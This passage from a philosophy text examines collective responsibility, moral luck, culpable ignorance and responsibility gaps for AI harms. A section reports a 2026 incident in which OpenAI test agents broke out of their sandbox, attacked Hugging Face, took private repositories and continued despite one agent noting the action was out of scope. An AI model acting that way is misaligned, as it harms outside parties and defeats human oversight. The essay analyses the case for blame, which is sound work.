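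Kagan thinks this reasoning applies to the torturers too. The victim was in mild pain at the start and agony at the end, so there must have been some press of a button after which he would have described his pain differently. Nobody knows which press it was, so each torturer risked being the one who made the difference.

The calculation about the chickens holds only if customers don't know how close the shop is to reordering, or whether a lost sale would change its order at all. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues that expected consequences don't solve the problem the way Kagan, Parfit and others suppose. Real suppliers often have some slack. If a shop throws away unsold chickens every week and changes its order only after a large fall in sales, a customer who knows that sales are steady may have almost no chance of affecting the order.

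In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky makes the more basic objection that there need not be a press that made the difference. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, you eventually have no heap, but it seems wrong to say that removing one particular grain turned it into something else. Severe pain may be like this. If so, there was no decisive press, so no torturer had a chance of making it, and Kagan has no probability to multiply by the harm. His argument assumes that a thousand presses can't make someone's pain worse unless at least one of them does, but the example puts that assumption in doubt.

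Kagan seems right about crates of chickens, where a definite number of animals depends on the order. His argument is weaker for pain. He could instead argue that each press does harm too slight to notice, since it presumably does something to the victim's nerves, but he would then have to explain why that should count if the victim feels no difference.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a different problem for the approach, which arises even if small expected harms are real. If one car journey does negligible expected harm, it is hard to see why anybody ought to drive less. If it does significant expected harm, almost every drive for pleasure seems wrong. Neither answer fits the common view that people should cut their emissions but may choose how.

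### When 900 people take part and 600 would be enough

Suppose a harm will happen if at least 600 people take part, and 900 do. If one of them withdraws, 899 remain and the harm happens anyway. At least 301 would have to withdraw to prevent it. If everyone knows this, each person's chance of changing the outcome is zero, and so is the expected harm he does by staying.

Uncertainty about the number of participants can change this. Suppose the harm is 1,000 deaths, and one participant thinks the number of others taking part is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 899. His own part matters only if exactly 599 others join in, which is one possibility out of 400, so he adds 2.5 expected deaths. If he instead believes that 1,199 others are each deciding independently, with a 75% chance of joining, he expects about 899 to join, and the chance of exactly 599 is far less than one in a trillion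 trillion. Judging him by expected harm would therefore condemn him in the first case but not the second, although he does the same thing and the same people die.

Parfit's rule about sets of acts does better here, but it needs amending. There is no single smallest group that could have prevented the harm, because any 301 of the 900 participants could have. Parfit notices the same difficulty when five people stand on the miners' platform and four would have been enough. A natural amendment is to include everyone who belongs to at least one of these smallest groups, which covers all 900 participants and still leaves out Fred Astaire.

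Kutz would hold the participants accountable too, if each intends to do his part in a joint project. Parfit's rule doesn't require a joint project, so it would still apply if the 900 people were factory owners who had never met.

### Responsibility is not a pie

The view that each of the 900 bears one 900th of the responsibility rests on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for any outcome, so extra contributors leave less for everyone else. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to this assumption in 1985, and Kaiserman calls it the pie fallacy.

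It is a fallacy to treat responsibility as a pie to be divided among contributors. Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead, and a second assassin, whom the first has never heard of, fires at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed the man. The first assassin has done the same thing, with the same aim, as if he had acted alone, and his bullet was still enough to cause the death. It would be odd if a stranger's crime halved his responsibility. Both men can be fully responsible, because shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%. People may find the pie tempting because compensation normally does have to add up to what the victim lost.

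Kaiserman does think that each assassin is less responsible for the death if the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him, because each shot then only helps to cause the death. Zimmerman disagrees, since every cause needs some help from its surroundings. Kaiserman would also consider the first assassin less responsible if the second bullet came from a gun that went off by itself, so his reason isn't that the second assassin takes on part of the responsibility. He adds that both assassins may deserve as much blame as if one bullet had been enough, since neither knew that the victim was hardy.

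Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, uses the same two shootings to argue that we don't have a clear idea of how much each person contributes. If causing a death means supplying what produces it, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough. If it means making a difference, each contributes more when the victim is hardy, because that victim would have lived if either man had not fired. Another example makes this second idea attractive. Five soldiers must all press a button to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one refuses. He seems to be the hero who saved them, though he controlled only one of the five buttons. Bernstein sees no principled way to choose between the two ideas.

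She also argues that the leading theories of causation can't measure contributions in a way that fits our moral judgments:

- Some theories say that causes transfer energy to their effects. But if two soldiers have to press buttons and one of them dances on hers, she isn't more responsible for the launch.
- On the simplest counterfactual theory, something is a cause if the effect wouldn't have happened without it. That is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't give degrees.
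- David Lewis's later theory asks how far changes in the cause would change the details of the effect. Suppose a scientist puts a weapon on a launch pad for a test, and a politician breaks into the control system and fires it. Changing how the scientist placed the weapon would alter the launch more than changing how the politician pressed the button, but the politician is surely more responsible.

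A theory that takes account of norms and intentions can give better answers, but Bernstein thinks it does so by building our moral judgments into the causal claims.

The measures give quite different results for the 900 participants. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose that a person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on him. For each participant, 300 others would have to withdraw first, so his degree is 1/301. Kaiserman's measure divides contribution among the members of a group just large enough to cause the harm, which gives 1/600.

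| Measure of one participant's contribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference made by withdrawing | 0 |
| Equal share among all who took part | 1/900 |
| Kaiserman | 1/600 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/301 |

If Blomberg is right that other causes don't reduce a person's blame, none of these figures measures how much blame that person deserves. Bernstein points out that if responsibility did follow causal contribution, it would partly depend on luck, such as whether the victim happened to be hardy.

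### Responsible without being a cause

*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) argues that a person can be responsible for a harm he didn't cause. So even if a participant didn't cause a harm because his withdrawal would have changed nothing, it doesn't follow that he isn't responsible for it. In the paper's example, two workers at a chemical plant sit in separate rooms, each with a button. A chemical is leaking, and the plant will explode unless both press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to talk. Each decides to keep reading his magazine, and the plant explodes.

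Neither worker could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other wasn't going to press his button. Sartorio still thinks both are responsible for it. Otherwise each man's wrongdoing would excuse the other, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly.

In a second version, a machine controls the other button, and the machine jams. The worker doesn't know this and keeps reading. Sartorio thinks he is to blame for not trying but isn't responsible for the explosion. She also thinks his failure to press didn't cause it. If it did, we would also have to say that a man on a beach caused a child's death by not swimming out to her, even if sharks would have stopped him. But whether a person or a machine fails in the other room can't affect what the worker causes. So he didn't cause the explosion in the first version either, although he is responsible for it there.

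The leak and the two workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion. Sartorio compares the workers to someone who sits completely still at the end of a concert. His failure to clap seems rude, and he would still have failed to clap if he had moved only one hand. Each worker is responsible for the joint failure. So, by Sartorio's principle that responsibility passes from causes to their effects, each is also responsible for the explosion, though no act or omission of his own caused it.

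This could explain how Carl is responsible for the death in the bathtub even if his litre wasn't a cause of it. The victim drowned because the helpers poured in at least 100 litres, and Carl may be responsible for that even though the others poured in enough without him.

But Sartorio's two verdicts conflict with Zimmerman's and Kaiserman's reason for rejecting the pie. They hold that a person's responsibility depends only on facts about him, the outcome and the connection between them. If so, the worker's responsibility shouldn't depend on whether a colleague ignored the other button or a machine jammed. They could say that each failure was enough to ensure the explosion, and so caused it in both versions. But that would make the worker responsible, when the machine jams, for an explosion he couldn't have prevented even with a willing colleague, which many people will find hard to accept.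 The dispute may matter less for blame, since he knowingly ignored the same danger for the same bad reason in both versions.

### Many hands

The two workers knew what was at stake, but people in large organisations often don't. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for the results of a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them. He thought that individual officials could still be responsible for what they did, and didn't want to blame only the person at the top or only the group as a whole. The hardest cases are those in which it seems right to blame an organisation but nobody in it had enough knowledge or control to be blamed personally.

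In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. An inquiry found failures of design, monitoring and safety procedures, and earlier incidents in which ships had sailed with open doors. Prosecutors charged seven company employees with manslaughter and had to show that the danger was obvious to the defendants. The case collapsed because communication inside the company was so poor that prosecutors couldn't prove the defendants had known about the earlier incidents.

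Kaiserman suggests looking further back in time. A doctor who skips compulsory training on a drug can be responsible for harming a patient with it, even if she has no way of knowing the danger by the time she prescribes it. People who could have fixed a company's poor communications may likewise be responsible for what others later failed to notice. This probably deals with many cases, but only those where somebody had the power to fix the problem and some reason to think it needed fixing.

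We can also ask who ought to prevent the next disaster. This is a question about what philosophers call forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring something about. A person can have this duty without having caused the problem. David Miller mentions the capacity to help as one ground for it. For example, a bystander may have to help someone who has fallen over even though he didn't push her.

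AI specialists have much of this capacity, since they understand the technology better than most people and many of them can influence how it develops. An algorithm that recommends posts on a social network, for example, shows people more of what they already like so that they stay longer and see more advertisements. Even when it works exactly as its designers intended, it may leave people with little contact with opposing views, which is bad for democratic debate. A programmer who wrote a small part of it on instructions may not have been able to foresee this, but the profession as a whole could have learned much more by sharing what its members know. It is therefore more reasonable to expect foresight from the profession than from one programmer. Each programmer should still make a reasonable effort to find out what the work may do, and one who never thinks about it may be as negligent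 as the worker who left his keys in the bulldozer.

Relying on specialists in this way creates problems. Outsiders can't easily check a claim that nobody could have foreseen some harm. And if specialists decide which social effects a system should have, they gain power over questions that belong to everyone. They can at least tell the public what they know. In 2021, for example, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told the US Senate and the European Parliament that the company knew its algorithms were doing harm and had misled the public about it.

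### Who experts think should act

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI, ranging from fraud to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one.

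The study defined an actor's responsibility by three things:

- obligation, or how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm

Experts gave a single rating covering all three, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They rated seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, organisations that deploy AI, providers of infrastructure such as computing power, governance actors (including governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and other people affected by AI.

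For most risks, the median responsibility rating was 4 to 5 for both general-purpose developers and governance actors. Other affected people had medians of 2 to 3, although experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so developers and governance actors could both be rated "primarily responsible" for the same risk.

These ratings are about who should address the risks, so we can't infer from them who would be to blame for a disaster. Contributing to harm was only one part of the definition, and a government could get a 5 for a danger it did nothing to create. Because each rating combined three things, we also can't tell whether experts rated developers highly for causing the risks or for being able to reduce them. The study didn't rate individual researchers, so a high rating for a company doesn't mean that each of its engineers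 is highly responsible, even in the forward-looking sense.

The experts weren't a representative sample. Some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data wouldn't settle them.

Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, nobody can end up responsible, so they would keep the main responsibility with developers and governance actors. But a developer that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others, so they think voluntary action won't be enough and suggest measures such as regulation, legal liability and compulsory insurance.

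## Outcomes the contributor does not control

When many people each add a little to the chance of a disaster, luck may prevent it. Since nobody has died, they may conclude that they did nothing wrong.

Suppose two drivers have neglected their brakes and drive home too fast along the same street. A child runs out in front of one of them and his car kills her, while the other meets nobody and gets home safely. Both men knew the same things and took the same risk, and neither controlled where the child was. Yet most people would blame the first driver much more, and the law treats him much more harshly. In England the maximum sentence is two years in prison for dangerous driving and life for causing death by dangerous driving.

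### Two careless drivers and a careful one

Thomas Nagel's 1970s essay *Moral Luck* discusses two equally careless drivers, only one of whom kills a child. People generally believe that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control, which implies that the two drivers deserve the same blame. But people also believe that carelessly killing a child is much worse than being careless and killing nobody. Nagel argues that these beliefs conflict and that neither is easy to give up.

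Nagel thought luck affected much more than the results of what people do. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and a man leading a harmless life in Argentina might have become a camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. People also don't choose the temperament they are born with. If we stop blaming people for anything that depends on luck, there may be hardly anything left to blame them for. Nagel didn't claim to have a solution.

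Bernard Williams's lorry driver, unlike Nagel's drivers, has taken every reasonable precaution when he runs over a child. Onlookers will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will also wish that he hadn't been the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. We would try to console the driver, but we would think less of him if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Susan Wolf, quoted in Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, calls that attitude "appalling".

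Agent-regret differs from guilt because the careful driver can feel it while knowing he isn't to blame. It may explain part of the difference between the two careless drivers. The one who killed the child has something terrible to live with and owes her parents a great deal, even if both men deserve the same blame.

Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, argues that they do deserve the same blame. The argument is short:

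1. To deserve blame is to be a fitting target for resentment and similar attitudes.
2. Resentment is fitting only when someone has failed to show others the regard he owes them.
3. A bad outcome isn't itself a failure of regard, and neither is the fact that someone caused it.

The outcome can't add to the blame a person deserves. If somebody injures you out of malice, you can resent the malice but not the injury itself. Talbert suggests that people think outcomes add to blame because a bad outcome draws attention to the motives behind it. If two drivers are equally careless and one of them kills a child, the death makes us notice that driver's carelessness and blame him more readily.

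We can still say that the first driver is to blame for the death, if we mean only that he caused it through blameworthy carelessness. Talbert rejects the stronger claim that the death makes the driver deserve more blame than he otherwise would.

Bernstein disagrees, and thinks that someone who injures a person may be more responsible than someone who, by luck, injures nobody. Talbert challenges those who hold this view to explain how the outcome itself could show disregard for anyone. That seems very hard to do, and Talbert seems right about blame, at least if blame is a response to how people regard one another.

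### When the gamble pays off

Suppose an engineer skips a safety check to finish a dangerous experiment on time, and nothing goes wrong. Nobody will blame her much, and her manager may praise her for meeting the deadline. Nagel would say that we do treat people this way, but that we can't reconcile it with the belief that luck shouldn't affect blame.

Williams thought success could even help to justify some gambles afterwards. His example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Whether the choice was justified depends partly on whether he becomes a great painter, which he can't know when he leaves. Williams didn't think success would give the family less reason to complain. The engineer's colleagues could likewise admire her results and still object that she had risked their lives.

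On Talbert's view, she deserves as much blame as if the laboratory had burned down. If a hundred engineers each take a 1% risk of killing someone, for equally bad reasons, we should expect about one death, but all hundred deserve the same blame. The view also implies that she would deserve no blame if she had made every reasonable check and the laboratory had burned down anyway.

She may also think that her success shows the experiment was safe, but one success is weak evidence, because a risky experiment can also succeed by luck. Suppose she initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. A safe result has a 99% chance if the risk is 1% and an 80% chance if it is 20%. One safe result should therefore raise her probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%.

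### Ignorance that is one's own fault

The engineer might say that she didn't know the experiment was dangerous. As with John and the treadmill button, that may not excuse her if her ignorance was her own fault. Three questions usually matter:

- Could she have foreseen this kind of harm?
- How much should she have done to find out?
- If she is to blame for not finding out, is she also to blame for what she did in ignorance?

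As with dual-use research, it is enough that she could have foreseen the kind of harm. How thoroughly she ought to investigate depends on the danger and on how hard it is to check. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or B < P × L. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experiment will do £10 million of damage, and a check costing £2,000 would halve that chance. The check would prevent £5,000 of expected damage, so she ought to do it. If she has already noticed something odd, the probability is higher and she ought to investigate more thoroughly.

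The formula is a reasonable minimum, but it weighs other people's losses against her burdens as though one person bore them all. Someone who accepts a constraint against doing harm will probably want her to take on burdens greater than the losses they would prevent, especially if those losses are deaths.

Holly Smith's classic example for the third question, from her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, as he should have. He is doing his best with what he knows when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame for the injury, the blame must come from his earlier failure to read the journal. Philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing.

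Two doctors might both fail to read an article on treating a condition in newborns, and only one of them might ever treat a baby who has it. If the baby is injured because that doctor hadn't read the article, and luck can't affect blame, both doctors deserve the same blame for not reading it. The doctor who treats the baby has more to answer for and perhaps repair, but the injury doesn't make his neglect any worse.

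Gideon Rosen thinks tracing implies that we can rarely be sure anybody deserves blame. If the doctor didn't realise that he ought to read the journal, he is to blame only if that ignorance was also his fault, so we need to look for a still earlier failure. The search ends only when we find something he knew was wrong at the time, and we can rarely be sure that there was any such moment.

Many philosophers reject his assumption that blame must start with a knowing wrong. In an example of George Sher's, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets the dog. She never decided to take a risk with it, and we may search her past in vain for a moment when she did, but most people would still blame her. This case is awkward for Talbert too, since the woman may love the dog, and forgetting it need not show any lack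 of regard. (Talbert lists Sher among the philosophers who would question the argument.)

Most careless people at work aren't like her, though, because they were warned or chose not to ask. A manager who tells his staff not to bring him bad news can't plead ignorance of it later, and even Rosen could blame him if he knew that giving that order was wrong.

### Is it wrong to impose a risk if nothing happens?

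Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results has to say this did no harm, and perhaps a little good, since the man enjoyed it. One who judges acts by their expected results would say it was terrible, because it had a one in six chance of killing someone. Nearly everyone would agree that the man deserves blame. It is less clear whether he wronged the stranger, who is no worse off.

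John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk wrongs people by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps on a common, a walker who misses them all has still had fewer safe paths than he was entitled to. This explains the wrong to the walker better than the wrong to the sleeper, who wasn't choosing between paths. It may be simpler to say that people have a claim against others not to have their lives risked without a good enough reason, and that the man with the revolver violates this claim whether or not the gun goes off.

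People can't have a claim against being exposed to any risk at all, because then nobody could drive to work without violating it. A careful driver imposes a very small risk on pedestrians, and she has a good reason to travel. Pedestrians also benefit from a rule that allows careful driving, since most of them ride in cars or buy things that arrived by road.

Even tiny chances count when a great deal is at stake, as Parfit argued about voting. If an experiment gives each of 8 billion people a one in a million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. People who run such an experiment therefore need a very strong reason before anyone knows how it will turn out.

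### The paralysis argument

If people must justify even small risks, it might seem that they can never safely do anything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill (2021) develop this worry into an objection to the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument briefly. With its steps spelled out, and a trip to the shops as the example, it goes like this:

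1. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people do things, for instance by holding up another car at a junction.
2. Such changes affect when couples conceive, and so who is born. Those people affect others in turn. Over the centuries, the trip will lead to many deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and prevent many that would have.
3. The driver can't foresee any of this, and has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues.
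4. The deaths result from something she did, so she will have done harm. If she had stayed still, she would only have allowed the other deaths.
5. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, saving an equal number of people isn't enough to justify the deaths.
6. Buying milk isn't enough to justify them either. So she ought to stay at home, and in general people ought to do as little as possible.

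A consequentialist can stop at the third step, because the unforeseeable deaths and rescues cancel out in expectation. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing can't, because the constraint forbids killing one person merely to save another.

Many other people's choices come between the trip and the deaths, but this doesn't show that the fourth step is wrong. Other people's choices don't always reduce responsibility, and the trip can also lead to deaths without them. A passing car disturbs the air, and small disturbances can eventually change the weather, including where a storm strikes.

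Mogensen and MacAskill think the best response is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the distant future. If a person's actions are likely to do enough good over the long term, that good can outweigh the harm she also does. Defenders of constraints are unlikely to welcome this, because many of them value constraints partly for leaving people free to live their own lives.

Unruh replied in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the act increases somebody's risk of harm, as judged before the act. The trip to the shops will harm particular people in the distant future, but as far as anyone can tell in advance, it doesn't make harm more likely for any of them. So on her view, the constraint against doing harm doesn't apply to those effects.

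An invented case shows what this reply commits Unruh to. A sealed box contains a red card and a blue card, each with a different stranger's name on it, and you can't find out which name is on which card. If you leave the box alone, the person named on the red card will die, and if you shake it, the person named on the blue card will die instead. Each stranger has a 50% chance of dying whether or not you shake the box, so neither has any reason beforehand to object to your shaking it. On Unruh's view, the constraint therefore doesn't forbid shaking it, even for a trivial reason. Some people will find that callous, because someone may die who would have lived if you had left the box alone.

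If you could open the box and read the cards, shaking it would raise a particular person's chance of death from zero to certainty, and you would need a much better reason to shake it. So the reply works only when the harm is unforeseeable, and refusing to look doesn't make it unforeseeable. The reply doesn't help someone whose experiment gives everyone a one in a million chance of dying, because that experiment increases everyone's risk beforehand.

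### When an AI system acts on its own

AI systems can now do harm that nobody intended or foresaw in detail. Some philosophers think this creates responsibility gaps, where nobody is morally responsible for a harm. They worry that the system itself can't be responsible, and that the people who made or used it lacked the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.

*A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) lists several things that responsibility gaps are supposed to threaten. Andreas Matthias thinks they threaten society's moral framework and the basis of legal liability. Robert Sparrow thinks they make it impossible to fight a moral or lawful war with autonomous weapons. John Danaher worries that the public will lose trust in the law if people want to punish somebody for a death but nobody deserves punishment.

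Gogoshin agrees that there are gaps but doesn't think they make matters much worse. On this view, blame was never as valuable as people suppose, and its real benefit is encouraging people to behave responsibly and to take responsibility for what they do. Societies can encourage both without finding somebody who deserves to suffer, and should concentrate on the people and interests behind an AI system. This is plausible if the main aim is to prevent further harm, but less satisfying for a victim who wants somebody to admit to treating him badly.

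Kiener argues that harms from AI leave too many people responsible, not too few. He means that these people are answerable, or have to explain and justify their conduct to those it harmed. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. Kiener calls this strict answerability because the person needn't have been at fault. Williams's lorry driver is answerable to the child's parents because he killed her and drivers have an obligation to avoid accidents. His answer may be just that he did his best and couldn't have stopped in time, but he can't refuse to give one.

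Unlike someone under strict liability, an answerable person can escape blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener takes his main argument from John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something remains after someone fails to do it. If you promise to take your children to the beach and can't, you still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people leaves him with reasons after the accident. Answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do, and walking away would insult them.

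David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his. The parents seem to want the driver to assure them that he was careful, which only he can do. Saying that he owes them an explanation simply because he knows what happened, as any considerate witness might, doesn't seem to capture this.

Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and so are the testers, designers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed to it. A smaller contribution may weaken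 someone's obligation to answer for the crash, but it doesn't remove it.

Luck still affects who has to answer for harm. In another version, a fault in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. Without that fault, one in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Kiener says that only Dan is answerable, since the fault in Carol's system didn't cause anything. This is acceptable only because being answerable for harm isn't the same as being to blame for it. If Carol had been careless, she would deserve the same blame whichever fault came first.

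The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a responsibility gap is usually a gap in blame, and Kiener accepts that nobody may be to blame for an accident that many people must answer for. His view has a practical problem, though, because if a hundred people are answerable, they may all assure the victims that everyone did their best without explaining why the car crashed. Kiener suggests asking those with the greatest responsibility first, which helps only if they can be identified.

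It is also unclear how the constraint against doing harm applies to machines. Kamm points out that this depends on what the constraint is for. Quinn based it on the victim's say over his own body, and a pedestrian has that say whether a person or a computer is driving. So if the constraint protects victims, designers can't avoid it by leaving the decision to a car. But a reason based on the agent's own point of view, such as Williams's appeal to integrity, may not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

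Unlike a driver, a designer chooses a rule years before anyone knows who will be in danger. If cars that minimise deaths would lower everyone's risk, Unruh's view suggests the constraint might allow her to build them, even though a driver at the scene mustn't run over one person to save five. How to classify her choice may also depend on the unsettled conventions Woollard mentions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

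In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks by itself.) OpenAI designed and ran the test, which measured how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do. The test was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, and the company describes the agents' actions as unintended.

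According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code inside Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

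OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but it had good reason to expect this kind of harm. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. In early July, agents also caused an outage in part of OpenAI's infrastructure. So the company had weeks to prevent what it had started, just as the woman with the poisoned teapot had until the afternoon.

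The New York Times later reported a more serious failure, in an article reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all such reports seriously but recognises "a need to move faster". If the Times is right, the executives can't plead ignorance, because the employees had told them what to look into.

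OpenAI accepted some fault in August, when it wrote that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It was admitting that it reacted slowly, but not that it was wrong to run the test as it did. The mention of hindsight also makes the signals sound harder to read than they may have been. Whether ignorance excuses OpenAI depends on what it could have known in May, and its own staff had noticed the problem by then.

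Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the attack a foreseeable failure that resulted from OpenAI's choices to build a system with these abilities, set the conditions and aims of the test, and leave the safeguards off. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who dislikes the word "rogue" for a system that was doing a task people had set it.

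The agents weren't just following instructions, however. None of them alerted a human, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes a message in which one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but proposed continuing because its peers were doing it. We would blame a person who wrote that message. If AI agents can't deserve blame, then perhaps nobody deserves the blame that a human burglar would. But the people who ran the test can still be blamed for their carelessness, since even a human intermediary's free choice wouldn't have excused them if they could foresee it.

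It is harder to say which people at OpenAI were careless. An executive who put speed before monitoring would deserve more blame than an engineer who never heard about the events in May, and the two employees who gave the warning may deserve none.

On Kiener's view, OpenAI would have to answer to Hugging Face even if it had taken every precaution. It has partly done so by publishing its report and letting outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers how the agents behaved and reasoned, not who at the company was at fault. METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour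 and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with its causes.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. By September the company thought the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning strategies their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks. If that is right, the people who trained the models share responsibility for the attack with those who were supposed to contain the models.

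The immediate damage was limited. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the damage could have been much worse if something similar had happened inside a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI would have had far more to repair, and the public would have been far angrier. But if Talbert is right, OpenAI would have deserved no more blame, because its staff would have taken the same precautions with the same knowledge. By the same reasoning, a company that tests its models just as carelessly but has never had a breach deserves as much blame as OpenAI.

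OpenAI had a good reason to run the test, since it needs to know what its models can do before it releases them. It had to disable some safeguards to find out. But according to its technical report, the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A monitor that only alerted a person wouldn't have changed what the test measured, and OpenAI has now set up alerts of this kind. The value of the test might have justified some risk to outsiders, but it doesn't seem to justify running the test without anyone watching closely enough to stop it.

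## How people judge direct and indirect harm: the experiments

Philosophers often support a claim about Carl by reporting what most people would say about a case. Psychologists test these reports by giving people short stories that differ in one respect and asking them to judge the characters. Most of the experiments below used participants from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, so the participants aren't representative of people in general.

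### Acts and omissions

In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron published experiments on acts and omissions. In their best-known story, John, a tennis player, is having dinner with Ivan, a better player he must face the next day. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending he recommends a salad dressing that contains it, and in another he says nothing when Ivan orders the dressing himself. John wants Ivan to fall ill in both endings, but many participants thought keeping quiet was less immoral than recommending the dressing. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm by omission over equal or even smaller harm by action. A 2020 replication by Jamison, Yay and Feldman found the same difference.

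Calling this a "bias" implies that these participants were making a mistake. A defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm would say that they had noticed a real moral difference. The finding also conflicts with Rachels's expectation that people would see no difference once the motives and outcomes were the same.

People may also decide how bad an act was before they decide whether it counts as doing harm. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found evidence of this in 2008. In one of their stories, a doctor disconnects a dying homeless man from a respirator. When the doctor acted out of contempt rather than mercy, people were more likely to say that he ended the man's life and less likely to say that he allowed it to end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2020 study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the end of life.

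This supports Rickless's view that the enemy who takes away the jumper's net seems like a killer only because of his malice. It is also a problem for anyone who argues that an act was wrong because it was doing harm. If people call an act "doing" because they already think it wrong, the label can't be independent evidence that the act was wrong.

### Rocks and carts

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people treat removing a barrier as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 people, using four stories in which a cart injures Tom. In three of the stories, John behaves as Sue did with her cart: he pushes the cart (Push), doesn't put a rock in its way (Stand by) or takes away the rock that would have stopped it (Remove). In the fourth, he puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way (Block).

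Each story had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have acted differently. In the other, he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to. Each participant read one version of one story, and 30 people judged each version.

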